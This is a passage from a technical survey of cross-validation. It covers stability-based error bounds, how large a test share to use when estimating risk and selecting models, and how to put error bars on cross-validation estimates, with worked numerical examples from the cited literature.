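Cornec (2010), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors*, derives bounds for many splitting schemes without using the VC dimension. The main assumption is that withholding a share p of the examples changes the predictor by at most λ(2p)^α, except with a small probability δ. A large λ means an unstable rule. The change can be measured by the risk, by the average change in loss or by the largest change in loss, which correspond roughly to the three kinds of stability above. For a loss between 0 and 1,

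P(|T − F| ≥ ε + λ(2p)^α) ≤ 2·exp(−2npε²) + δ

The exponential is Hoeffding's bound for the noise of a test set of np examples, and λ(2p)^α covers the substitution error. With α = 1, and leaving out the small δ, the expected error is at most

2λp + √(2/(np))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p* = ½·(λ²n)^(−1/3)

At this p, the bound equals 3(λ/n)^(1/3). Cornec's constant is about 0.31 instead of ½ because the paper first doubles the term 2λp to absorb δ.

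| λ | Best p, n = 1,000 | Bound on expected error | Best p, n = 100,000 | Bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The test set should be smaller for a less stable rule, because withholding data harms such a rule more. When α = 1, making λ eight times larger divides the best share by four. For other values of α, the best share is of order (λ²n)^(−1/(2α+1)). Cornec proves this kind of stability for nearest neighbours only with α below 1/3, so the best share falls faster than n^(−3/5).

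The table assumes that λ stays the same as n grows. If the excess risk follows a learning curve A·t^(−b), withholding a small share p raises the average risk by about A·b·n^(−b)·p, so the λ for the average risk shrinks like n^(−b). Putting this λ into Cornec's rule gives a share of order n^(−(1−2b)/3), the same rate as in the earlier calculation for b < 1/2. A constant λ is the most pessimistic case, in which withholding a tenth of the data does as much harm with a million examples as with a thousand.

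### Why the test set need not grow under uniform stability

If the largest change in loss is also small, Cornec gets a bound that no longer depends on the number of test examples. Apart from small failure terms, it is

P(|T − F| ≥ ε + 2λp) ≤ 4·exp(−ε²/(3200·λ²np²))

For leave-one-out, p = 1/n and the exponent becomes −nε²/(3200·λ²), so the guarantee improves with n even though each test set has only one example. This is because no single example can change the average of the n losses by much. Its own loss has weight 1/n, and the example changes each of the other losses only slightly.

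Cornec gives the expected error of the leave-one-out estimate as order λ/√n, which can't be right for very stable rules. A rule that ignores its data has λ = 0, but its estimate still varies by about 1/√n. The proof omits the effect of an example on its own loss, and including it gives order (1 + λ)/√n.

The result doesn't apply to hold-out, where each test example has weight 1/(np) instead of 1/n, so the test set still has to grow.

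Cornec concludes that leave-one-out is best under uniform stability when n is large. Part of this preference comes from a loose step in the proof, which uses the effect of withholding a whole fold as an upper bound on the effect of replacing one training example. Using the effect of one example directly gives scatter of order (1 + λ)/√n for any fixed number of folds. The remaining advantage of leave-one-out is its smaller substitution error, since the term 2λp is 2λ/n instead of 2λ/V.

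Uniform stability of order 1/n limits the effect of one example, but a fold contains n/V examples, and their combined effect can stay at order 1/V however large n becomes. *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners* constructs cases of penalised risk minimisation and stochastic gradient descent in which the error of V-fold cross-validation does not vanish as n grows. The paper recommends a bias-corrected version and proves an exponential bound for it.

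Uniform stability is known to hold for a useful but limited set of learners. The same paper lists support vector machines, penalised risk minimisation, stochastic gradient descent and neural networks with a simple architecture. Cornec adds a weaker, high-probability version for the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, if the classifiers it combines are stable. For a large neural network, a user would usually have to assume stability.

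### Bounds on the training error and on the gain from folds

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, bounded the risk of stable rules using either the training error or the leave-one-out estimate. For a uniformly stable rule with a loss of at most M, the training-error version in *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* is

F ≤ training error + β + (βn + M)·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n)

With M = 1, β = 1/1,000 and 1,000 examples, the risk exceeds the training error by at most 0.16 at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. With β = 0.01, this limit rises to 0.86, which is nearly useless. The bound is informative only if β is well below 1/√n.

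Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2011) concluded that, for many stable rules, averaging over V folds reduces the variance by a factor of nearly V compared with testing on one fold. Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues (2013), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Cross-Validation via Loss Stability*, obtained a stronger result from a weaker condition, loss stability. This is roughly the mean squared change in the loss on a new example when one training example changes. Nachum and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity. Both papers concern the risk of a randomly chosen fold predictor (S) rather than the full-sample risk.

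### Where these bounds go wrong

Nachum and colleagues tested this theory on the majority rule with coin-toss labels. With 1,000 examples, removing one example changes the rule's prediction in about 1.3% of data sets. Removing one of ten folds changes it in about 10%, and removing half of the data changes it in about 25%. As V falls, the rule becomes less stable, so bounds based on hypothesis stability become looser, even though the estimate becomes more accurate, as shown earlier.

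Nachum and colleagues find that, with two folds, the hypothesis-stability bounds extended from leave-one-out to V folds exceed the true mean squared error by a factor of order n, and the bound of Kumar and colleagues exceeds it by a factor of order √n. Kumar and colleagues' bound may still be nearly optimal for the worst rule with a given stability, but a user can't rely on it or the hypothesis-stability bounds to choose V.

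Leave-one-out can estimate risk much less accurately than the training error does. For the majority rule, the training error has a mean squared error of 1/(4n), or 0.00025 for 1,000 examples, while leave-one-out has 0.0066, about 26 times as much. This is consistent with Kearns and Ron's bound, which contains the factor 1/δ and so allows rare but large errors, like those that exact ties cause here.

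Nachum and colleagues also found two mathematical errors. Theorem 5.3 of Kearns and Ron states that leave-one-out must be inaccurate for a rule without error stability. The proof assumes that the changes in risk can't cancel, but they can:

1. Let the inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with true label 1 above 1/2.
2. On the full sample, the rule returns a predictor whose risk equals the share of ones among the training labels. On any smaller sample, it always predicts 0.
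3. In cross-validation, the rule therefore makes a mistake on exactly the examples labelled 1. The estimate is the share of ones, which equals the full-sample risk on every data set.
4. But the predictors in the splits have a risk of 1/2. With two examples, this differs from the full-sample risk by 1/4 on average.

We can still make the weaker claim that a rule whose risk changes mostly in one direction gives a biased estimate, because the average of T − F is always the drop in the learning curve between n − 1 and n examples.

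The proof by Kale and colleagues fails for a different reason. They fix one fold as the test set, average over the data in another fold, and assume that the test error then equals the predictor's risk on average. Suppose the rule always predicts 0, half of all labels are 1, and 60% of the labels in the fixed test fold are 1. Averaging over the other fold leaves the test error at 0.6 and the risk at 0.5. The claimed variance reduction may still be true, but this proof doesn't establish it. Nachum and colleagues report no such error in the later theorem of Kumar and colleagues.

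The corrections do not affect Kearns and Ron's upper bounds or their examples of why error stability is not enough. The bounds based on hypothesis stability also remain valid for leave-one-out, the scheme they were made for.

### What stability now delivers

Lei gives a short proof of such a bound. If the loss is at most B, and removing one training example changes the loss on a new example by at most ε on average, then leave-one-out satisfies

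E(T − F)² ≤ B²/n + 6Bε

The proof expands the square into products of two losses. Because all the examples come from the same distribution, Lei can swap a training example with a new one in these products without changing their expected value. After the swaps, the products nearly cancel, and stability bounds what is left.

For k nearest neighbours and the 0–1 loss, ε is about k/n, so the bound on the mean squared error is roughly (1 + 6k)/n. With 1,000 examples, the RMS error is at most about 0.084 for one neighbour and 0.18 for five. These bounds hold for every distribution and any number of features, although the VC dimension is infinite. For the majority rule, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.077, about 12 times the actual value, but both shrink like 1/√n.

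A bound on the average squared error requires only that ε tends to zero. Lei's exponential bound on the probability of a large error requires the largest possible change in loss to shrink faster than 1/√n. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and replacing a training example never changes it by more than 1/n, the leave-one-out estimate from 1,000 examples is within 0.086 of the learning curve at 95% confidence. That margin is twice the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for 1,000 fresh test examples. Lei also extends the bound to unbounded losses whose extreme values are rare enough, such as squared loss with Gaussian noise.

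### Probing stability by refitting

A user can get a rough idea of a rule's stability by refitting it on reduced samples:

1. Set aside 200 of the 1,000 examples and train on the other 800.
2. Remove one training example at random and refit. Do the same after removing 1% and 10% of the training examples, and repeat each removal about 50 times.
3. Compare each refit with the original predictor on the 200 examples. The share of changed predictions measures hypothesis stability, the difference in test error measures error stability, and the largest change in any loss gives a lower limit for β in uniform stability.

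The share of changed predictions is usually the most useful result, because the risk can't change by more than the share of inputs on which the predictions change. If 2% of predictions change, the difference in test error on 200 examples has a standard error of up to 0.01, so those examples can't reliably reveal a change in risk smaller than 0.01.

The user can't prove uniform stability with the probe, because uniform stability must hold for every possible data set. Even average stability is hard to establish, because all the refits come from a single sample. Suppose a rule is very unstable on 1% of data sets. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, the user would need about 300 independent data sets, or 240,000 examples at 800 training examples each. With the majority rule on 1,000 coin tosses, removing a single example changes nothing in more than 97% of data sets, so most users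 would see no instability, although the rule's leave-one-out estimate has an RMS error of 0.08.

The estimate can still be good when many predictions change. A rule that switches between the two predictors with risks of 0.200 and 0.201 changes 40% of its predictions, but the risk the user wants to estimate changes by only 0.001.

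## When the split is used to choose between models

People also use test errors to choose between candidates, which may differ in their number of features, penalty or learning rule. The user trains every candidate on the same training examples, tests them all on the same test examples and picks the one with the lowest error. Published advice on the test share for this kind of choice ranges from about 10% to nearly all the data. Authors who recommend small shares mostly want the chosen predictor to have a low risk, while those who recommend very large shares want to identify the true model, which can mean telling apart candidates with almost equal risks.

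### What the test set has to do

Ranking candidates is in some ways easier than measuring a risk. If training on 800 examples instead of 1,000 raises every candidate's risk by 0.006, their order stays the same. Much of the test noise also cancels, because only the examples on which two classifiers disagree affect the difference between their test errors. If they disagree on a share q of inputs and their risks differ by Δ, the variance of that difference is (q − Δ²)/(np). For two classifiers with risks near 0.155 that disagree on 5% of inputs, the standard error is 0.016 with 200 shared test examples, compared with 0.036 if each classifier has a separate test set of 200.

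To pick the better of two classifiers with 95% probability, the user needs about 2.7·(q − Δ²)/Δ² test examples, where Δ is the gap between their risks and q is the fraction of examples on which they disagree. A gap of 0.03 with 8% disagreement requires about 240 examples. A gap of 0.01 with 5% disagreement requires about 1,350, which is more than the user has, but choosing the wrong classifier would add only 0.01 to the risk.

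The bias from training on fewer examples matters if it differs between candidates. Suppose the linear classifier follows the fast curve, 0.15 + 5/t, and a more flexible rule follows 0.08 + 2.2/√t. After 1,000 examples the flexible rule is better, with a risk of 0.150 against 0.155. After 800 it is slightly worse, with 0.158 against 0.156. A user who withholds 20% of the data would therefore tend to choose the linear classifier, even with unlimited test data. The curves cross at about 840 examples, so the test share must be below 0.16 for the comparison to favor the rule that is better after retraining on all 1,000 examples.

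### Kearns's bound for hold-out selection

In *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, first presented in 1995, Kearns (1997) analysed how to choose a model's complexity with a single hold-out split. The candidates come from nested classes H₁, H₂, and so on, where H_d has d parameters and a VC dimension of order d. An empirical risk minimiser picks one predictor from each class using n(1−p) training examples, and the user keeps the one with the lowest test error, without retraining it.

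The bound on that predictor's risk uses two properties of the problem. The approximation rate A(d) is the lowest risk that any predictor in H_d can reach, and it falls or stays level as d grows. The estimation rate ρ(d, t) limits the gap between training error and risk after training on t examples. VC theory gives a rate of order √((d/t)·log(t/d)) for it, which holds for every distribution. With N candidates, the risk of the chosen predictor is, with high probability, at most

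min over d of [A(d) + ρ(d, n(1−p))] + a term of order √(log N/(np))

The last term accounts for the error added by choosing with a finite test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, all N test errors are probably close to their risks simultaneously, and the chosen predictor's risk can exceed that of the best candidate by at most twice the largest difference between a test error and its risk. With 200 test examples and 95% confidence, this limit is 0.24 for ten candidates and rises to only 0.29 for 100.

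Kearns assumes that a sufficiently complex class can fit any training set perfectly, so there is no reason to consider more complex ones. If the complexity needed for a perfect fit grows no faster than a power of n, the test term is of order √(log n/(np)). The proof covers only hold-out because it requires a test set independent of the training data. Kearns expected V-fold cross-validation to behave in much the same way.

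### The best share in the intervals problem

To find the best p, Kearns worked through a problem with one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true label alternates over s segments of equal width, and H_d contains every labelling with at most d segments. With fewer than s segments, the lowest possible risk is ½(1 − d/s), and with s or more it is zero. The calculation treats the bound as if it were the actual risk:

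1. Set the unknown constants to 1 and drop the logarithm from the estimation rate. The approximate risk is then ½(1 − d/s) + √(d/(n(1−p))) + √(log n/(np)) for d up to s.
2. Choose d. The part that depends on d is concave between 0 and s, so its minimum is at one end of that range. It equals 1/2 at d = 0 and √(s/(n(1−p))) at d = s, so s segments are best if there are at least 4s training examples.
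3. Choose p. The remaining two terms have the same form as the VC bound behind the cube-root rule, which gives

p* = x/(1 + x), where x = (log n/s)^(1/3)

The next table applies the formula to 10,000 examples, using base-2 logarithms. The last four columns give the approximate risk at the best share and at three fixed shares.

| Segments s | Best p | Risk at best p | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.75 |
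|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.338 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.242 |
| 500 | 0.230 | 0.331 | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.489 |

A more complicated target needs a smaller test share, and too large a share increases the risk more. Withholding 75% instead of the best share raises the approximate risk by about a tenth for 10 segments, but by nearly half for 500. A user who doesn't know s could withhold 30% and stay within 9% of the minimum in every row. Kearns drew the same qualitative conclusions but warned against using the formula's numbers, because they depend on the assumed constants. Even changing to natural logarithms lowers the first share from 0.52 to 0.49.

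### What happened in the experiments

Kearns then ran the selection on simulated samples of 5,000 examples, with 30% of the labels flipped at random and targets of 10, 100 and 500 segments. Each plotted point was the average of ten trials. Because the target was known, the program could calculate the true risk of the chosen predictor exactly.

For the target with 10 segments, any test share from 0.10 to 0.50 gave nearly the lowest risk, but with 100 segments, 0.50 was clearly too large. A test share of about 0.10 did nearly as well as the best one for all three targets. The best share was predicted to fall as the number of segments grew, but the predicted fall was too small to confirm.

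For 5,000 examples, the formula recommends shares of 0.52, 0.33 and 0.23, all well above 0.10. The test term is probably too pessimistic. It allows for the largest deviation among all the candidates, but predictors with similar numbers of segments agree on most test examples, so much of their noise cancels when they are compared. Choosing a slightly wrong number of segments also adds little to the risk. The evidence for 0.10 comes from one artificial problem with few trials, though Kearns reports similar curves when a hold-out set is used to decide how long to train a neural network. The paper on galaxy redshifts credits Kearns with the 80/20 split, but his experiments favour something closer to 90/10.

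Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, compared hold-out at p = 0.1 with two methods that train on all the data and penalise complexity. The target had 100 segments, and the labels had 20% noise. Vapnik's guaranteed risk minimisation chose too few segments when the sample was small. The other method, based on minimum description length, fitted the noise until the sample reached about 2,500 examples. Hold-out was not the best method at any sample size, but it was always fairly close to the better of the other two.

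Kearns and colleagues also show that the error of hold-out exceeds that of any other selection method by at most the sum of two terms. The first is large only if the learning curve drops abruptly between n(1−p) and n examples, and the second shrinks as the test fraction p grows. Withholding a tenth of the data therefore risks little if the learning curve is an ordinary, smooth one.

In 1997 Guyon used VC theory to derive a scaling law in which the best test share falls like 1/√d, where d is the VC dimension. This is faster than the d^(−1/3) of the cube-root rule, and quadrupling d halves a small test share. Joseph's ratio rule for linear regression also has an inverse square root, because both terms it balances shrink like 1/size instead of 1/√size. The same scaling appears when the test set is used only to decide when to stop training a neural network. The best share is then about 1/√(2k)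 for k parameters, or 7% for 100 parameters.

### Looking for the true model

Shao made a very different recommendation in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993). The goal was to find the linear model with the best predictive ability, which among correct models is the one without superfluous features. Shao proved that the probability of leave-one-out finding this model does not tend to 1 as the sample size n grows. Withholding a share of the data that tends to 1 fixes this, provided that the training set also keeps growing. In the abstract, Shao calls this "a somewhat shocking discovery", because leave-one-out withholds only one observation at a time, a share that tends to 0.

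*Consistency of Cross Validation for Comparing Regression Procedures* (Yang, 2007) gives an example simple enough to calculate. Each outcome is a mean μ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Model 1 always predicts zero, and model 2 predicts the average of the training outcomes. If μ is zero, both models are correct, but model 2 has an unnecessary parameter.

Suppose the user averages the squared errors over every possible split with the same p. It follows from Yang's proof that, for large n, cross-validation picks model 2 when

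n·(average outcome)²/σ² > 1 + 1/(1−p)

If μ is zero, the left-hand side is the square of a standard normal variable, whatever the sample size, so the probability of choosing the unnecessary parameter depends only on p. The next table gives this probability and, for 1,000 examples, the probability of wrongly choosing model 1 when μ is 0.1σ.

| Test share | Picks model 2 when μ = 0 | Picks model 1 when μ = 0.1σ |
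|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 16% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 56% |

For any fixed test fraction p, more data makes the user less likely to miss a nonzero mean, but no less likely to choose the model with a nonzero mean when the true mean is zero. So p must tend to 1 as the dataset grows if the user wants to be sure of eventually finding the true model. With 1,000 examples, however, a user who withholds 90% for testing will miss a mean of 0.1σ more than half the time.

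The two mistakes also increase prediction error by different amounts. Leaving out a mean of 0.1σ adds 0.01σ² to the expected squared loss of every prediction. In the samples where a 90/10 split wrongly selects model 2, estimating the mean adds only about 0.004σ² on average, and this increase shrinks like 1/n. The extra parameter is therefore tolerable for a user who only wants good predictions, but not for one who wants to know whether the mean differs from zero.

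### Resolving the gap between candidates

Lei gives a condition that covers both kinds of problem, in a strengthened version of a theorem by Yang. The setting is regression with squared loss. Let e(t) be the excess risk of the worse of two candidates after training on t examples, measured from the best possible predictor. Cross-validation with a fixed number of folds, or a single split, picks the better candidate with a probability that tends to 1 if the training set keeps growing and

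np·e(n(1−p)) → ∞

The theorem assumes that the worse candidate's excess risk exceeds the other's by at least a fixed proportion, so the gap between them is of order e. The standard error of the comparison is of order √(e/(np)), because two predictors close to the truth are also close to each other, so most of their test noise cancels. The gap therefore exceeds the standard error by a growing factor exactly when np·e grows without limit.

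How large p must be therefore depends on how fast the worse candidate learns:

| Worse candidate | Excess risk after t examples | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model with too many parameters | of order 1/t | p/(1−p) grows without limit, so p tends to 1 |
| Flexible rule that learns slowly | of order t^(−α), with α below 1 | np grows faster than n^α |
| Model that can't fit the truth | does not shrink | np grows without limit |

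Shao's result belongs in the first row. The oversized model's excess risk shrinks as fast as a larger test set improves the ability to detect it, so at a fixed p, more data doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. The test fraction p must therefore approach 1. V-fold cross-validation can't meet this requirement, because its p is at most 1/2. Lei points out that reversing the folds can meet it if the number of folds grows, since each model is then trained on one fold and tested on all the others.

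In the second row, a test share that tends to zero can be enough. In Yang's example, α = 1/2 and √n·log n test examples suffice. Ignoring constants, this is 22% of 1,000 examples but only 1.4% of a million. If at least one candidate is a flexible, nonparametric rule, Yang recommends splitting the data in half. *Cross Validation for Comparing Multiple Density Estimation Procedures* (2007) finds the same contrast with Shao for density estimation. It also cites Yang's earlier result that how to split the data when comparing two classifiers depends on how often they disagree, as in the calculation of test-set sizes above.

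Yang's simulations show the same pattern at ordinary sample sizes. They compared a straight line, a quadratic curve and a smoothing spline on 100 to 1,600 examples, with splits from 90/10 to 10/90:

- When the truth was a straight line, more data at a fixed split did not make cross-validation better at choosing the line, because the quadratic model was also correct.
- When the truth was quadratic, the choice tended to improve with more data.
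- When the truth was a line with a narrow dip, only the spline could fit it, and averaging over random 90/10 splits had little difficulty choosing it.

Averaging over 100 random splits did best overall, and a single split was clearly worse. So repeated splitting helps at a given sample size, even though it can't fix a split ratio that fails as the sample size grows.

Small test shares work best in Kearns's experiments because the user wants low risk and keeps the hold-out predictor. Identifying the exact number of segments s would require detecting a gap of 1/(2s) in approximation error, or 0.001 for 500 segments. A user who wants good predictions doesn't need to detect this gap, because choosing 499 segments instead of 500 raises the lowest possible risk by only that amount. Withholding more data, however, raises the risk of every candidate. A user who retrains the winner on all n examples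 avoids that increase and can use a larger p, as long as the candidates' learning curves don't cross.

Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, divides selection methods along the same lines, into those that work in the long run if a correct model of fixed size exists and those that work if none does. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) therefore advises against any universal ratio. It recommends that, for the best long-run predictions, the ratio of test to training examples tend to zero in nonparametric problems and to infinity in parametric ones. It adds that five folds, ten folds and a 30% hold-out all lack these long-run guarantees in simple regression models.

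With 1,000 examples, these limits matter less than the size of the gap in risk between the models. Suppose the user wants to know whether a tenth feature is useless. On the fast curve, ten fitted parameters add 5/t in excess risk, so one more adds roughly 0.0005 at 1,000 examples. No split can reliably detect such a small difference, and ignoring it barely harms the predictions. It is much easier to choose between the linear classifier and a rule whose risk is 0.03 higher, and ten-fold cross-validation has enough test examples to do so.

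### Guarantees for many candidates

An oracle inequality compares the chosen candidate with the one that someone who knew the true distribution would choose. van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, prove one for N candidates. For any δ > 0, and under conditions on how the loss varies,

expected risk of the choice ≤ (1 + 2δ)·(expected risk of the oracle's choice) + C·log(N + 1)/(np)

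where C depends on δ and on the loss. The last term shrinks like 1/(np), faster than the 1/√(np) in Kearns's bound. In regression, the inequality can also hold for excess risks in place of risks. If the oracle's excess risk shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the price of choosing then becomes negligible for any fixed p, even though cross-validation may not always pick the same candidate as the oracle.

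The theorem assumes that the test set is at least some fixed share of the data, so it doesn't apply to leave-one-out. It also gives no reason to keep p small, because the oracle also has only n(1−p) training examples. The constants are large. For the 0–1 loss with ten candidates, 200 test examples and δ = 1/2, the last term is about 1.6, so the inequality guarantees nothing at the size of the running example.

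*Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* uses the VC dimension to bound the error of choosing a class of predictors and then learning within it. The best class is selected if every estimated risk differs from the true risk by less than a certain fraction of the gap in risk between the best class and the next best. This requires both the training and test sets to be large enough, so p can't be close to 0 or 1, but the bounds don't give a single value for p because the gap is unknown. They also assume an independent sample for fitting the final predictor. As the paper acknowledges, such pessimistic bounds may have no practical use.

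### Reporting the winner's risk

Whatever test fraction the user chooses, the lowest test error among the candidates underestimates that model's risk on average, because it may be low partly by luck. Suppose ten candidates all have a risk of 0.155, and the user tests each on a separate set of 200 examples. The lowest of the ten test errors averages about 0.116, and with 100 candidates it averages about 0.091. If the candidates share a test set and any two disagree on only 5% of inputs, the lowest of ten averages about 0.138. The choice does no harm here, since all the candidates are equally good, but the reported risk is too low on average.

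Rotating the folds makes the estimates less noisy, which reduces this optimism but doesn't remove it. Cawley and Talbot argue in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias in a score used for selection. If the score is noisy, the user can overfit the choice of model, just as a learning rule can overfit its training examples.

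The simplest remedy is an additional test set that is not used to choose the model. With 1,000 examples, the user could train the candidates on 600, choose one using another 200 and test it on the last 200. The final test error is an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's risk, but its standard error is again about 0.026. If the user uses this result to choose another candidate, the test error is again optimistically biased.

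Nested cross-validation uses every example in the final test without letting it influence the choice of the predictor it tests. With ten outer folds, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 100 examples.
2. Run ten-fold cross-validation on the other 900 and pick the candidate with the lowest average error.
3. Retrain that candidate on all 900 examples and test it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other nine outer folds and average the ten test errors.
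5. To get the predictor to use, run the same selection on all 1,000 examples and retrain the winner.

For 20 candidates, the first four steps take 2,010 fits and the last takes another 201. The average estimates the risk of the whole procedure, including the selection, at 900 training examples. It doesn't estimate the risk of any one candidate, because different outer folds may select different candidates. If the selections vary a lot but the test errors hardly do, the candidates are probably too close for 1,000 examples to separate, and the user can choose the simplest or the one that needs the least computation.

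## Putting an error bar on the result

Suppose that ten-fold cross-validation of the linear classifier gives 155 mistakes on the 1,000 examples, an estimated risk of 0.155. Researchers usually compute an error bar for this estimate by treating the error rates on the ten folds as independent measurements, which often makes the bar too short. Better methods exist, but they are designed for estimates of different quantities, and none works for every learning rule.

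### Why the spread of the fold errors is too small

The usual calculation divides the sample variance of the V fold errors by V and takes the square root. The sample variance measures how far the fold errors lie from their own average. If something shifts all of them together, the average shifts too, and the sample variance doesn't change. Its expected value is therefore Var(T₁) − Cov(T₁, T₂), not Var(T₁). Combining this with the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives

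Var(T) − expected value of the usual estimate = Cov(T₁, T₂)

If the covariance between folds is positive, the usual variance estimate is too small on average. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the true variance is 2.1 times the estimate, so the standard error should be 45% larger.

Part of the covariance comes from the 800 training examples that any two of the ten classifiers share. Ten fold errors are also too few to estimate the variance well. Even if they were independent, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about a quarter.

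Using the 1,000 individual losses solves the second problem, because their sample variance divided by 1,000 is much less noisy. But dividing by 1,000 still assumes that the losses are independent, and Bates and colleagues call the resulting intervals naive.

### Three covariances and only one run

In 2004, Bengio and Grandvalet showed that the covariance matrix of the n losses contains only three distinct numbers:

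- a₁, the variance of one loss;
- a₂, the covariance of two losses in the same fold;
- a₃, the covariance of two losses in different folds.

For 1,000 examples and ten folds, adding up the matrix gives

Var(T) = a₁/1,000 + 0.099·a₂ + 0.9·a₃

The naive estimate assumes that the covariances a₂ and a₃ are zero, but even tiny values matter because there are so many pairs of losses. With a₁ = 0.131, setting both covariances to 0.0001 raises the standard error by a third, even though the correlation between any two losses is then less than 0.001.

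Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator computed from one run's losses is unbiased for this variance under every distribution. Trying to build one from products of losses shows the difficulty. Let μ be the expected loss. The expected value is a₁ + μ² for a squared loss, a₂ + μ² for a product of two losses within a fold, and a₃ + μ² for a product across folds. Weighting these values as in the formula above gives Var(T) + μ², because the weights add up to 1. Removing μ² would require an unbiased estimate of it, but the expected value of every available product also includes a₁, a₂ or a₃, which are all unknown.

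The theorem leaves several options open. An estimator can be biased in small samples but become accurate as n grows, if the learning rule is stable enough. It can be unbiased for a restricted set of distributions, or designed to be too large. The user can also run more fits than a single cross-validation needs.

### The correction for random splits

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, corrected the standard error for J random splits. If ρ is the correlation between the test errors of two splits, then

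Var(average) = (1/J + ρ/(1−ρ)) × expected sample variance

The user doesn't know ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio use the approximation given earlier for random splits, in which only the overlap between test sets matters and ρ equals the test fraction p. This turns the factor into

1/J + n_test/n_train

For ten 90/10 splits, the factor is 0.1 + 100/900 = 0.211 instead of 0.1, so the standard error is 45% larger. The next table gives the factor for ten splits at other test fractions, with typical standard errors for 1,000 examples. It assumes that the approximation is exact and the risk stays at 0.155.

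| p | Factor | Uncorrected SE | Corrected SE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.153 | 0.0158 | 0.0195 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.0109 | 0.0158 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.0072 | 0.0135 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 0.529 | 0.0055 | 0.0127 | 130% |
| 0.5 | 1.100 | 0.0036 | 0.0120 | 232% |

The correction matters more for larger test sets because they overlap more across splits. At p = 0.5, the uncorrected standard error is what 10,000 fresh test examples would give, but the user has only 1,000 examples in total. Adding splits makes the uncorrected figure even more misleading, because it shrinks towards zero while the corrected one approaches 0.0114.

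Nadeau and Bengio tested the method on letter recognition, using 500 samples of 300 examples each to evaluate and compare a classification tree and a deliberately weakened nearest-neighbour rule. Significance tests with the uncorrected variance rejected true hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%. With 90/10 splits, the corrected test rejected them about 10% of the time or slightly less, and using more than 15 splits hardly increased its power. They also proposed a more conservative method, which repeatedly cuts the data in half, runs the procedure on each half and compares the two results. This method usually overestimates the variance because it trains on less data, and it needs several times as many fits.

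People also apply the factor to V-fold cross-validation, with J = V. But test folds don't overlap, so the argument for setting ρ to p no longer holds. If the fold errors are nearly uncorrelated, the correction makes the interval for ten-fold cross-validation about 45% too wide.

### An interval for the risk of the fold predictors

Bayle and colleagues prove that the naive interval is valid for large samples if its target is S, the average risk of the V fitted predictors, and the learning rule is stable. For the 0–1 loss, the 95% interval is

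T ± 1.96·√(T(1−T)/n)

Choosing S as the target removes much of the dependence between losses. If unrepresentative training data make all ten classifiers worse, T and S rise together, and the shift cancels in T − S. This difference is close to an average of n independent terms, one for each test example, so a central limit theorem applies.

The stability condition concerns the loss on a new example minus the predictor's risk. When one training example is replaced, the mean squared change in this difference must shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² is the variance across test examples of the loss averaged over training sets. A rule with uniform stability of order 1/n meets the condition, because its mean squared change is of order 1/n². Weaker conditions are enough when the number of folds is fixed. The paper's other variance estimator, which averages the variances within the folds, gave nearly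 identical results in the experiments.

Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals on particle-physics and flight-delay data, drawing 500 training sets at each of several sizes from 700 to 11,000 examples. Their intervals covered the target close to 95% of the time, even with 700 examples. The hold-out interval had about the right coverage but was much wider, while the uncorrected interval from repeated random splits covered the target too rarely in every case. They also computed intervals for ridge regression from a concentration inequality, the kind of result used to prove the guarantees in earlier sections. Even the narrowest of these was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals in that experiment.

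Instability caused more trouble in comparisons of two learning methods. With a less regularised neural network and deeper random forests, every test except hold-out gave false positives too often, although the intervals for each method's own error remained good. Much of the noise from individual examples cancels in a comparison, so the same instability is larger relative to the noise that remains.

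### An interval for the full-sample risk

A user who retrains needs an interval for F, the risk of the full-sample predictor. Bates and colleagues tested the naive interval for this target by simulating 90 examples with 1,000 features, four of which affected the label, and fitting a penalised logistic regression. Naive 90% intervals missed the true risk 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so correcting it would make the intervals about 1.6 times as wide.

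Their remedy is a form of nested cross-validation. It has the same name as the scheme for choosing between models in the previous section, but it measures the error of the cross-validation estimate:

1. Cut the data into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other nine folds.
3. Train on all nine folds and test the predictor on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two error estimates, and subtract the estimated variance of the test error from step 3.
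5. Repeat for every fold and many random partitions, and average the results.

The subtraction works because steps 2 and 3 don't use the fold set aside. Given the other nine folds, the expected test error on this fold equals the predictor's risk, so the noise in the test error simply adds to the squared error of the cross-validation estimate. The average in step 5 is therefore an unbiased estimate of that squared error for nine-fold cross-validation on 90% of the data. Bates and colleagues multiply it by 0.9 to adjust for the full sample size.

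The next table shows how often 90% intervals missed F in some of their experiments.

| Data | Examples | Features | Naive: missed | Nested: missed | Nested width / naive width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
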